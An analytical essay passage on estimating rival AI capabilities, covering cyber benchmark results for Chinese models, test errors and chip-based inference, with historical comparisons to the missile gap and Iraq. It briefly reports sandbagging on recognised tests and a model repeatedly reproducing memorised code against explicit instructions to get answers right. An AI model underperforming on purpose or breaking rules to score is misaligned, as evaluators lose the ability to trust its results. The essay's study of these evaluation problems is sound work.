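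Anthropic's 410 attempts are presumably ten at each of the 41 flaws, and attempts at the same flaw tend to have similar results, so they provide less evidence than 410 independent attempts would. If every attempt were independent, GLM-5.3's true success rate would be between about 9% and 16%. If the model always succeeded on some flaws and always failed on the others, the 410 attempts would count as only 41, and the range would be roughly 4% to 26%. Even if every attempt were independent, a difference of six successes would be too small to show which model is better. Mythos Preview could be six percentage points ahead of GLM-5.3 or three behind.

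The same caution applies to a result that makes GLM-5.3 look much more capable than earlier models. On a second benchmark, built by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in four of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never succeeded. If two equally good models had four successes between them, one model would have all four about one time in eight. The Japanese results are better evidence of a jump between the two Z.ai models, because GLM-5.3 reached the top tier of ExploitBench on eight flaws and GLM-5.2 on none.

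All of these ranges cover only errors due to chance. A faulty test, or tasks that don't resemble the real ones, can cause much bigger errors.

### Errors that make a rival look weaker

Weak elicitation is the most common of these errors, and the Japanese test had a severe case. In the first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, far below its predecessor's 2.80. The testers then read the logs and found that on 32 of the 41 flaws, the model had never called the tool that grades its work, so anything it had built scored zero.

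They changed three settings at once for how their software handled the model's reasoning: whether it sent earlier reasoning back to the model, kept new reasoning in the context, and explicitly switched on reasoning mode. The average rose to 8.34. GLM-5.2 also improved, but only to 3.37. The institute could not tell which change had mattered most.

If an institute had published the first result, it would have told the Japanese government that Z.ai's new model was practically harmless. 日本時事新聞 reports that the testers expected a higher score because others had already described the model as a strong attacker. They might not have investigated the low score if the model had been less familiar. This suggests that evaluators check surprising results more carefully than expected ones, which helps if their expectations are right but otherwise entrenches their mistake.

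Better tools can raise a model's score even when the original test set-up has no faults. The security company NSFOCUS reports that, in its own attack software, GLM-5.3 solved 95.02% of the CyberGym tasks and GLM-5.2 solved 93.63%. Z.ai reports 84.5% and 77.2%. On these figures, GLM-5.2 in NSFOCUS's software beats GLM-5.3 in Z.ai's set-up. NSFOCUS has an interest in this result, and I would not rely on the exact figures, but it is plausible that its software raised the scores. UK AISI, which made no special effort to tune its set-up for open models, says that it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI found a smaller effect in mathematics, where GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

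Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, also lowers the score. A developer could train a model to do badly on tests it recognises, or a model could hold back without anyone intending it. Judged by the score alone, either case would look much like the first Japanese run. Z.ai probably didn't train GLM-5.3 to sandbag, since it advertised the model's cyber skills and outsiders measured similar ones. Such training is a more serious worry when a developer wants to avoid attention. A tester who finds a low score should check for a broken set-up first and hidden ability second. The Japanese institute warns that failing to find a capability under one set of conditions doesn't prove the model lacks it.

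### Errors that make a rival look stronger

Contamination, by contrast, can inflate a model's score. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result, presumably because recalling the original code makes the planted changes easier to spot.

The 80% figure comes from the planted flaws and does not cover the three completed attack scenarios. It also does not mean that 80% of the successes were fake, because in some of those runs the model had already reached the finding and what it remembered only supported that finding. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so contamination may distort the gap between two models less than it distorts either model's score.

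The best estimate of the gap comes from Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that he found Chinese models to be four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. If contamination explains the whole difference, it makes the lag look about four months shorter. The effect is probably smaller, because private tests may also cover different skills. His analysis is older than GLM-5.2, but that model fits the pattern. Z.ai had placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, yet it did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on an uncontaminated software test that CAISI had built.

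ExploitBench uses public flaws, so GLM-5.3 may have read about some of them. There are two reasons to doubt that this explains its score. First, GLM-5.3 shares a base model with GLM-5.2, so both had access to any write-ups in that model's training data, yet GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much. However, Z.ai's later training included practice on cyber tasks, some of which may have resembled the benchmark. Second, Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws, which it can't have memorised. Those were selected examples with human help, so they show that the skill exists but not how reliable it is.

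Simplified tests also make an attacker look stronger than it would be in practice. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. ExploitBench runs V8 without the other protections of a browser. These simplifications affect every model in the comparison, so they matter more for judging what GLM-5.3 could do to a bank than for judging whether it is behind Mythos Preview.

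### Budgets and safeguards

A longer time limit helps some models more than others. ExploitGym, another benchmark in the *GLM-5.3* results, has 869 tasks, and Z.ai reports scores for two time limits. When the limit rose from two hours to six, GLM-5.3 went from 105 solved tasks to 130, Kimi K3 from 36 to 70 and GPT-5.6 Sol from 216 to 293. GLM-5.3 therefore solves almost three times as many tasks as Kimi K3 with two hours, but less than twice as many with six. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over GLM-5.3 grows from 111 tasks to 163.

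The same limit on tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) can also cost much more for one model than for another. UK AISI gave every model 100 million tokens for each run on its simulated network. At list prices, this cost roughly $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker with $85 could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times. Equal token limits are sensible for comparing skill, but they understate what a cheap model offers someone with a fixed amount of money. Raising the limit doesn't always change how models compare, though. When UK AISI raised it on its short tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, each Chinese model still matched the same American ones.

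Safeguards create a different mismatch. In the Kimi K3 test, the institutes switched off the American closed models' safety systems, such as filters that block dangerous requests, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. CAISI had done the same for its July comparison with GLM-5.2. This is the right choice for measuring maximum capability. But the public can't use the American models in that form, so the comparison overstates how much more help an ordinary criminal would get from them than from the foreign ones.

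Both sides' models kept their refusal training, which could have lowered the Chinese scores. The effect was probably small, since GLM-5.2 never refused in the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged GLM-5.3's safeguards weak and warned that its release makes advanced attack skills available to more people. A comparison of models as the public receives them could thus put GLM-5.3 ahead of American models that are better at hacking. Anthropic, which employs these researchers and competes with Z.ai, has an interest in that conclusion, but the mismatch follows from the published test conditions alone.

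### When the model cheats

An evaluator also has to decide how to score correct answers that a model reached by breaking the rules. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and got the right answers. A grader who looks only at answers would count these runs as successes. They shouldn't count if the goal is to learn whether the model can find flaws in unfamiliar code, although a real attacker wouldn't care how the model had found the flaw.

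How an evaluator scores cheating can affect the result more than any other difference in this section. METR tested an American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. More lenient scoring produces a longer estimate, and the longest here was about 24 times the shortest.

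## Judging systems that outsiders cannot test

The testers in the last two sections could all run the models they judged. Governments also want to know about systems they can't run, such as a model a laboratory hasn't released, a service closed to foreigners, or software used by an army. Analysts have to infer what these systems can do from the traces people leave while building them.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
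|---|---|---|
| Chips | The most computation a laboratory could have used | How much went into one model, and how good that model is |
| Data centres | Size, power supply and rough date of completion | Whose work runs inside, and on which chips |
| Procurement notices | What an agency wanted to buy, and when | Whether it got the system, and whether the system works |
| Papers | Methods, claimed scores, sometimes computing time | Whatever the authors left out |
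| Staff and job advertisements | Which skills a laboratory wants and how fast it is growing | What the staff have achieved |
| Human sources | Plans and secret systems that leave few other traces | Whether the source knew, understood and told the truth |

### Chips, buildings and tenders

Training a large model takes a lot of computation, so analysts often start by estimating how many chips a developer has. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, which it shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it. That many chips would provide 438 million chip-hours in a year. DeepSeek reports using 2.8 million, about 0.6% of that, to train V3, the model it released in December 2024. The rest could have gone to experiments, customers' questions, High-Flyer's trading or a much larger secret model,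 and an analyst can't tell which from the chip count.

The computation needed for a given level of skill also keeps falling. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that it drops by a factor of four each year, and report that Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks the factor could be ten. After two years, the same chips could do work that once required 16 times as many under the first estimate, or 100 times as many under the second. An analyst who uses an old rule to estimate a rival's capability from its chips will therefore guess too low, and nobody knows the right correction.

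Satellite photographs can show a data centre's size and its power lines, which limit how many chips can run there. The photographs are most useful when a laboratory keeps its chips together. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek and High-Flyer spread theirs over several sites, so a photograph of one site could miss many of them. They also note that DeepSeek boasted in job advertisements of access to tens of thousands of chips. Recruiters exaggerate, but this boast is somewhat more believable because it contradicted the company's public image as a laboratory that managed with very little.

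Military systems have the least public evidence available about them. Remler (2026) argues in *Red Lines* that no Chinese company can refuse the Communist Party's requests, although practical difficulties slow the army's adoption of commercial AI. If so, the army could obtain a model at least roughly as capable as the best one released in China. That model is still a poor guide to what the army actually uses, because a general-purpose model has to be made to work with a ship's sensors and crew. A tender for such a system would show that someone wanted it, but not that a working version existed.

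### The $5.6 million training run

The training cost of DeepSeek's V3 model is the best-known case of outsiders arguing over indirect evidence. Anyone could test the model because DeepSeek had published its weights, but outsiders had to take the company's word for the cost. The cost mattered because it affected how many such models China could build despite American limits on chip exports.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a cost of $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were 2,048 H800s, a version with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The report states that the sum leaves out earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips.

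Outsiders could check whether this much computation was enough. Training takes roughly six operations for each token of text and each parameter that the model activates. V3 activates 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Epoch AI calculated that 2,048 H800s could deliver this in the reported 55 days at 23% of their theoretical maximum. A figure above 100% would have shown that the claim was impossible. Epoch AI considered 23% unimpressive and was more puzzled that the run had cost so much. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for training costs to estimate 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure, but a cost of only $2.9 million, because its implied price per hour was lower.

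These checks make the claim plausible, but they aren't independent of DeepSeek. Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, but the number of training tokens comes from the company's own report. If DeepSeek had actually trained on twice as much text, the run would have needed about twice the computation, and neither calculation would have shown the difference.

A figure for the final training run leaves out searches for good settings, which can use a lot of computing time. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another open model, describes a search for the best learning rate, which controls how fast a model changes during training. For one stage of training, the developers tried four values, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That comes to about 37,000 chip-hours, seven times what DeepSeek reported for all of V3's post-training (the tuning that follows the main run).

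Investors mostly ignored the V3 figure for a month. They sold technology shares after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025, because they feared that developers would need far fewer expensive chips. Nvidia lost about $600 billion in value in one day, a record, according to TechSpot. But many people were comparing the price of one training run with American companies' entire budgets. Patel and colleagues put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model of similar ability, in the tens of millions of dollars. On that basis, V3 was several times cheaper to train, perhaps more than ten times, which is an impressive saving but much smaller than the comparison with entire budgets implied.

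The correction caused new confusion. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, and TechSpot presented this as the "true costs" behind the $5.576 million. The larger sum covers a whole fleet of chips, including those that High-Flyer used for trading, so the two figures measure different things and can both be right.

In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in a peer-reviewed *Nature* paper that turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000. Epoch AI's estimate of about $1 million, based on the original R1 paper, was about three times too high, though Epoch had warned that it was guessing one important setting. Patel and colleagues went further, arguing from the same paper that DeepSeek kept quiet about R1's computation because disclosing it would have revealed how many chips the company had. If the $294,000 figure is accurate, R1 used little computation and their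 explanation was wrong.

Lewis Tunstall, an engineer who refereed the paper, called the peer review of such a model "a very welcome precedent", according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Referees can question a paper's methods, but they don't audit a company's data centres. The cost of the final training runs is now fairly well supported, but DeepSeek's research spending and the full list of its chips remain unverified.

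### Competing claims about the chips

In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, said that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, powerful chips that American companies couldn't legally export to China. The newsletter Stratechery guessed that he had misread a tweet by Patel, who had written of "over 50k Hopper GPUs". Hopper chips include the H100, but also the H800 and the weaker H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with export rules. Patel and colleagues put the number of H100s at about 10,000. If Stratechery is right, Wang's claim was a more alarming version of Patel's estimate rather than separate evidence.

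Stratechery also inferred the type of chip from V3's engineering. DeepSeek had reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for managing communication, a difficult change that makes sense mainly if the connections between chips are slow. This is good evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, as it claimed, but it can't show that the company had no H100s elsewhere.

In June 2025 American officials still maintained, in comments to Reuters, that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the export ban. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Neither side was neutral, since Nvidia wants to sell chips in China and the officials had export controls to defend. The Reuters article that CTV News carried in September reported that DeepSeek had acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, an older restricted chip, and had used them for preparatory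 work. This did not settle the dispute over the H100s, because High-Flyer had reportedly bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the ban.

In February 2026, a senior American official made a stronger claim in a Reuters report published by Deccan Herald. The official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, probably in Inner Mongolia. The official wouldn't disclose how the government knew, and predicted that DeepSeek would remove the technical signs of American chips. That prediction may be true, but it makes the claim hard to test. Finding the signs would confirm the claim, but if there were none, outsiders couldn't tell whether DeepSeek had removed them or had never used the chips.

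At about the same time, unnamed sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had withheld its unreleased model from American chipmakers, which often receive models early to adapt their products. The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* reports that, even with these sources, Reuters couldn't determine why. DeepSeek might have wanted to hide its chips, help the Chinese chipmaker Huawei or follow a government request.

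### Distillation as evidence about capability

In 2026 the American government began to cite distillation as a reason to discount Chinese models' test scores. In February, Anthropic had accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026) quotes a memo that the White House science office sent to agencies on 23 April. In it, the office argued that distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals but "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". An official who accepts this should expect a Chinese model to do worse in practice than on tests.

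Anthropic's records can show that someone collected Claude's answers, but not how much a Chinese model improved as a result, because Anthropic didn't see the training. Beijing called the American claims "unfounded accusations", and Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted industry technique. DeepSeek had told *Nature*'s referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. One referee found this credible because other laboratories had reproduced much of R1's success without such examples. That supports DeepSeek's account of R1 but doesn't refute the allegations about later models.

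*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026), published a day after the memo, directly tests the memo's claim. Lebovic gave models ten hacking scenarios based on vulnerabilities that he and his colleagues had found and never made public, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. One of the vulnerabilities let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus both outperformed Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the model that critics accuse them of distilling.

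This result is possible because developers can keep training a distilled model after it has learned to imitate the original. They can give it tasks with checkable answers and reward any method that works, including methods the original model never used.

Lebovic's results also support part of the memo. The earlier Qwen 3.5 scored well on public benchmarks but badly on his private scenarios, as the White House would predict. He concludes that the memo's claim was true a few months earlier but no longer holds consistently. Newer American models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, still beat GLM 5.1.

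The test covered only ten scenarios and one skill, hacking. It would also understate Opus 4.6's ability if Anthropic's safeguards blocked some of the model's attempts. British and American government testers later found GLM-5.2, the successor to GLM 5.1, about level with Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, so Lebovic's set-up may have favoured the Chinese models somewhat. Even so, a tie on hacking contradicts the idea that these models only look good on selected benchmarks. If GLM 5.1 turned out not to be a distilled model, the test would no longer bear on the memo's claim, but the model would pose the same hacking threat to a bank.

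Distillation matters more for forecasts. In September 2026, three American security agencies called it the "critical core" of Chinese developers' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). If they are right, Chinese progress might slow once American companies block the copying, though the models people have already downloaded would remain just as capable.

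The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that Anthropic also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot that month of passing some of their users' requests on to Claude. If this happened during a test, the tester would have measured an American model and attributed the score to a Chinese one. Testers can rule this out by running downloaded weights on their own machines, so they have a strong reason to distrust results that come only from a developer's service.

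### Who can run whose models

American officials can download most leading Chinese models and test them without permission, though access may come late. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, it promised to release the weights on 27 July 2026, and until then the public could use the model only through the company's service. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks and demonstrations might overstate the model's reliability. Slow publication has been a bigger obstacle than access. Remler counts only three Commerce Department assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, all published weeks or months after the models were released.

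Beijing has no equivalent access to the strongest American models. Their developers keep the weights secret, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Chinese testers are also unlikely to receive the versions with reduced safeguards that American developers lend to CAISI. They can see what a public model does when its safeguards allow a response, but not everything it could do.

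Still, the American agencies' allegations suggest that Chinese companies know the public models well. The September advisory, summarised in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), describes companies reaching American models through cloud providers and resellers that hide the customer's identity. Sixteen million exchanges are far more than most benchmarks require. The companies may not share what they learn with Chinese ministries, however. The agencies think the government probably knew about the copying, but it could have known without receiving test results.

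Chinese developers publish comparisons with American models. DeepSeek's report on V4 and Z.ai's results for GLM-5.3 both show American models ahead on some tests, and such admissions are more credible than claims of superiority. Chinese officials have published less precise judgments. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote an article naming Claude and GPT as examples of AI that could make it easier to find software flaws and turn them into weapons. The Korea Times' account of the article mentions no measurements. Chen may have secret ones, or he may be relying on what American companies say about their own products.

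American companies have reasons to make a restricted model sound powerful, since this attracts customers and justifies the restriction. Chinese analysts may underestimate the model if they treat these claims as advertising, or overestimate it if they believe them. They cannot run the model to check, and monitoring it would require American consent.

### Combining several reports

Bayes' rule shows how far a report should change someone's mind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American agency sees a 5% chance that a Chinese laboratory has secretly built a model better than any American one. This estimate, made before any report, is the agency's *prior*. A source then reports that the model exists. The source reports such a model 80% of the time when one exists (its sensitivity) and 10% of the time when none does (its false-alarm rate).

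In 1,000 situations like this, the model would exist in 50, and the source would report it in 40 of them. It would also raise false alarms in 95 of the other 950. The agency has received a report, so it must be in one of these 135 situations, and the model exists in 40 of them:

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 30%.

The report makes it six times more likely that the model exists, but the report is still probably false because the model was so unlikely to exist in the first place. Someone who hears "80% reliable" and concludes that the model probably exists has overlooked this.

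Now suppose a second agency reports the same thing. If it is only repeating the first source, it would repeat all 135 reports, true or false, so the probability stays at 30%. If it has its own source, with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes, it would confirm 32 of the 40 true reports but only 9.5 of the 95 false ones. The probability then rises to 32 / 41.5, or about 77%. An official who mistakes a repeated report for an independent one will therefore put the probability at 77% when the evidence supports 30%. The Iraqi informant known as Curveball is a notorious case of officials relying too heavily on a single source.

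Real sources are often only partly independent. Two analysts may write separate reports but rely on the same satellite photograph, or two officials may have read the same classified summary. If the second report confirms 90% of true reports and half of false ones, the probability that the first report is true rises only to about 43%. Counting newspapers is even less useful. The articles in Deccan Herald and The Standard both come from Reuters, and both attribute the claim about Blackwell chips to a senior Trump administration official.

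The false-alarm rate is usually the hardest number to find. An agency can review a source's past reports, but a newspaper reader knows almost nothing about an unnamed official's record. If the rate in the example were 30% instead of 10%, the first report would raise the probability to only 12%.

Hearing nothing from the source is also evidence. With the original numbers, it would lower the probability from 5% to about 1%. But if the laboratory hides its work so well that the source would notice a real model only 20% of the time, hearing nothing would lower the probability only to 4.5%.

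## Estimates that overstated a rival: bombers, missiles and Iraq

American intelligence agencies badly overestimated a rival's weapons in the 1950s bomber gap, in the missile gap that followed and before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Each time, analysts couldn't inspect the weapons, so they filled in what they didn't know with assumptions about what the rival wanted. Most of the figures come from National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' joint judgments. An agency that disagreed could give its own view in a footnote, so the declassified texts show which agencies argued for higher or lower numbers.

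### The bomber gap

The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* traces the bomber gap to an air display over Moscow in 1955. The Soviet air force apparently flew the same ten Bisons, its new long-range jet bombers, past the reviewing stand repeatedly in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20. Because some aircraft are always out of service, analysts assumed that up to 40 existed. The ten were probably all the Bisons the Soviets had built.

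From this, the agencies inferred that Soviet factories were building bombers rapidly. In 1954 they had expected about 100 heavy jet bombers by mid-1959. In March 1956 they forecast 400 Bisons by that date, plus 300 Bears, a propeller-driven type. They acknowledged that the estimate rested partly on judgments of "how Soviet leaders may assess their future requirements". They reasoned that Soviet leaders would want to destroy America's nuclear forces but wouldn't have missiles ready in time, and would therefore build many bombers. They calculated that 640 aircraft could reach American targets in a first strike in 1959. In the foreword, they warned that the Soviet Union might not build such a force.

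By 1957 the agencies were basing other forecasts on the bomber forecast. They now expected 500 Bisons by mid-1960 and calculated that this force would need about 350 tankers to refuel it in flight. They knew of no tankers in Soviet service but predicted that Moscow would have only about 150. Their count of bombers in service, however, was the same in October 1956 as in January, at 40 Bisons and 35 Bears.

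Army intelligence pointed out in a footnote that the Soviets would have to add more than ten Bisons a month to go from 40 to 500 in 45 months, but the evidence suggested they were building two or three. At three a month, they would have had about 175. Even that was too many, since the Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons in all. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* compares the forecasts of 700 to 800 heavy bombers with a force that never exceeded 150, plus 50 aircraft fitted out as tankers.

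The projections came from the Air Force, which wanted more bombers of its own. In July 1956 the U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, photographed nine Soviet bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. According to *Metz, France*, an online account that covers the flights, the White House used this evidence to turn down Air Force requests for more B-52s. But the White House couldn't reveal the source. When the CIA began giving out lower production figures that November, some members of Congress, who didn't know about the U-2, suspected that officials had inflated the earlier ones. Further study of Soviet aircraft factories brought the forecasts close to reality by 1958.

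### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed in February 1959 that the missiles were in mass production. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, reports that two of the agency's 1959 papers accepted this boast as fact. American analysts could follow the test flights but had not identified any launch site outside the test range.

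The first estimate after Sputnik predicted up to 500 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961. In August 1959 a panel of outside missile experts lowered expectations somewhat, because there had been only 15 test flights since its last meeting instead of the 20 to 30 it had expected. It concluded that the programme was proceeding at a deliberate pace, but still thought the Soviets could have 400 to 500 missiles ready by late 1962.

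The agencies based the low end of their next forecast on the output of one factory and the high end on the output of two. Yet the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) acknowledges that the agencies could get no evidence on how many missiles the Soviets were producing. Their forecast of missiles ready to fire was therefore based on an assumption about production. Someone who estimates a laboratory's secret models from its supply of chips makes a similar inference.

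| Date | Actual launchers | Forecast of February 1960 | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The forecast was almost nine times too high for a date only a few months away, and at least 35 times too high a year later.

The analysts knew they had not found the missiles, but they decided that the lack of firm evidence didn't mean there were none. That was partly reasonable, because the U-2 had never flown over large areas of the country. But Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile research, learned from American contractors how much work a missile force requires. They concluded that 500 missiles could take up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. The U-2 could easily have missed some missiles, but it is much less likely that every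 source would have missed half a million workers. In April 1960 a working group finished checking about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range.

Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, explained in a note of February 1961 why the agencies gave numbers. He called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" and wrote that the agencies would have preferred to give no numbers, but felt they had no choice because the ICBM was such a serious threat. Defence planners also needed figures, though a table of launchers for each year looks much more certain than the guesses it is based on.

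It was also hard to lower a forecast without arousing suspicion. In January 1960 senators demanded to know why the administration had changed its "yardstick" from what the Soviets could build to what they would probably build. Probable production is the better guide to a future force, but the change looked like a trick to make the missile gap disappear.

By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on a single forecast. For mid-1963 the Air Force predicted 700 Soviet missiles, the CIA's director 400, and the Army and Navy 200. The true number was 91. Parkinson and Potter note that the estimate's 36 dissenting footnotes supported the services' short-term interests. A large Soviet force strengthened the Air Force's case for more bombers and missiles, while the Army and Navy competed with it for money. Democratic senators, including John Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, took the Air Force's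 side against the Eisenhower administration. Khrushchev also benefited, getting some of the prestige of a missile force without having to build one.

Self-interest explains only part of the error. The State Department didn't buy missiles, but its analysts' forecasts were nearly as high as the Air Force's. Garthoff blames poor information and a habit of assuming the worst. Analysts thought that an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only waste money. The Army and Navy came closest to the truth, but they also had an interest in low figures, so their success is weak evidence that their method was better.

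### How photographs closed the gap

Showing that a missile force is small requires searching a lot of territory. Howard Stoertz, a CIA official who wrote a history of the missile gap for the agency, said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (1986) that the U-2 couldn't search enough of it. The flights ended when the Soviets shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960. That aircraft's targets had included Plesetsk and Yur'ya, two suspected missile bases.

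An American satellite returned the first usable photographs that August. They were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. By the summer of 1961, analysts had found three missile bases under construction, which they recognised because the paired launch pads looked like a pair at the test range. They also found that many suspected sites contained no missiles. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the September estimate later published by the State Department, reports good coverage of more than half of the areas where missile bases were most likely, so finding nothing there was now real evidence that the force was small.

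Other sources helped to explain the low number. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, told them in the spring of 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. Test flights revealed that the Soviets were developing newer missiles. Their first ICBM, the SS-6, was bulky and used fuel that could not stay in the missile for long, so they deployed only a handful while they waited for a better one. A later estimate published by the State Department puts the SS-6 force at four launchers at one base.

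The September 1961 estimate cut the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers and forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, when the true figure was 91. In 1961 the Air Force still believed that the Soviets had about 50, partly because it thought Moscow's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial missile force. But a government that is bluffing also acts aggressively.

### Spending with and without the gaps

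Supporters of air power were asking for more bombers long before the 1955 display. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear policy, notes that in January 1948 a presidential commission called for 120 more bombers than President Truman thought advisable. The false bomber gap probably affected the 1956 budget, when Congress gave the Air Force roughly $900 million more than Eisenhower had requested. But the Air Force would have asked for more aircraft anyway, and better intelligence helped the White House refuse some of them.

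The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that the gap was between forecast Soviet forces and planned American ones, so it did not measure existing arsenals. The CIA also maintains that its estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, citing Sputnik and public comparisons of the two countries' programmes. The agency has an interest in reaching that conclusion, but Sputnik alone would have alarmed many voters. The Eisenhower administration had already approved the main American missiles of the 1960s, the submarine-launched Polaris and the land-based Minuteman.

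Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, sped up both programmes in early 1961, while the official forecasts were still high. He did not reverse the increases when the agencies cut their figures in September, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The false estimates can therefore help explain why the build-up accelerated when it did, but much less why it continued. By then, the armed services, Congress and the prospect of real Soviet missiles gave the administration other reasons to keep building.

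### Team B

In the 1960s the agencies made the opposite mistake and underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would build. Garthoff describes how this led to a reassessment of Soviet aims and new alarm in the 1970s. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, allowed panels of outsiders to write competing assessments from the same secret evidence the agencies used. Two of the panels studied Soviet air defences and missile accuracy. The third, chaired by the historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet strategy and became known as Team B.

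Team B argued that Moscow sought the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It accused the agencies of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, which was a fair criticism of some earlier estimates. But its own forecasts were poor where they could be checked. It suggested that the Soviets might build 500 of their new Backfire bombers by early 1984, when they actually had about 235. It also found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, and suggested that this absence might mean the Soviets had already deployed one, which left no way for a failed search to count as evidence against the threat.

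The Team B exercise was a poor test of whether competition improves an estimate. The organisers chose people who already took a more pessimistic view of Soviet intentions than the agencies did, and they set up no panel to argue that the estimates were too high. A Senate committee concluded in 1978 that Team B represented only one segment of opinion. If the official estimate was already too high, a panel chosen this way was more likely to push it higher than to correct it.

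The outside experts who studied Soviet missiles in 1959 and 1961 were more useful. They had predicted how many test flights would take place and could compare that with the actual number. In September 1961 they also had the new photographs and concluded that no more than 25 launch pads were operational. Government and outside teams that assess a Chinese AI model would similarly learn more by predicting its score on a hidden test than by arguing over Beijing's intentions.

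### Iraq: the tubes and Curveball

UN weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and American agencies had few good sources there afterwards. The agencies knew that Saddam Hussein had hidden weapons programmes in the past. They had underestimated his nuclear work before the 1991 Gulf War and did not want to repeat that mistake.

The main physical evidence for a revived nuclear programme was an order for high-strength aluminium tubes. Iraq had tried to buy about 60,000 of them, and the United States and its partners intercepted a shipment in Jordan in 2001. CIA analysts thought the tubes were rotors for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Centrifuge experts at the US Department of Energy disagreed because they thought the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick to be a sensible choice. The tubes were 81 millimetres across and also matched an artillery rocket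 that Iraq was already making. The US Army's experts on such weapons wrongly advised that the tubes were a poor fit for rockets, which strengthened the CIA's case.

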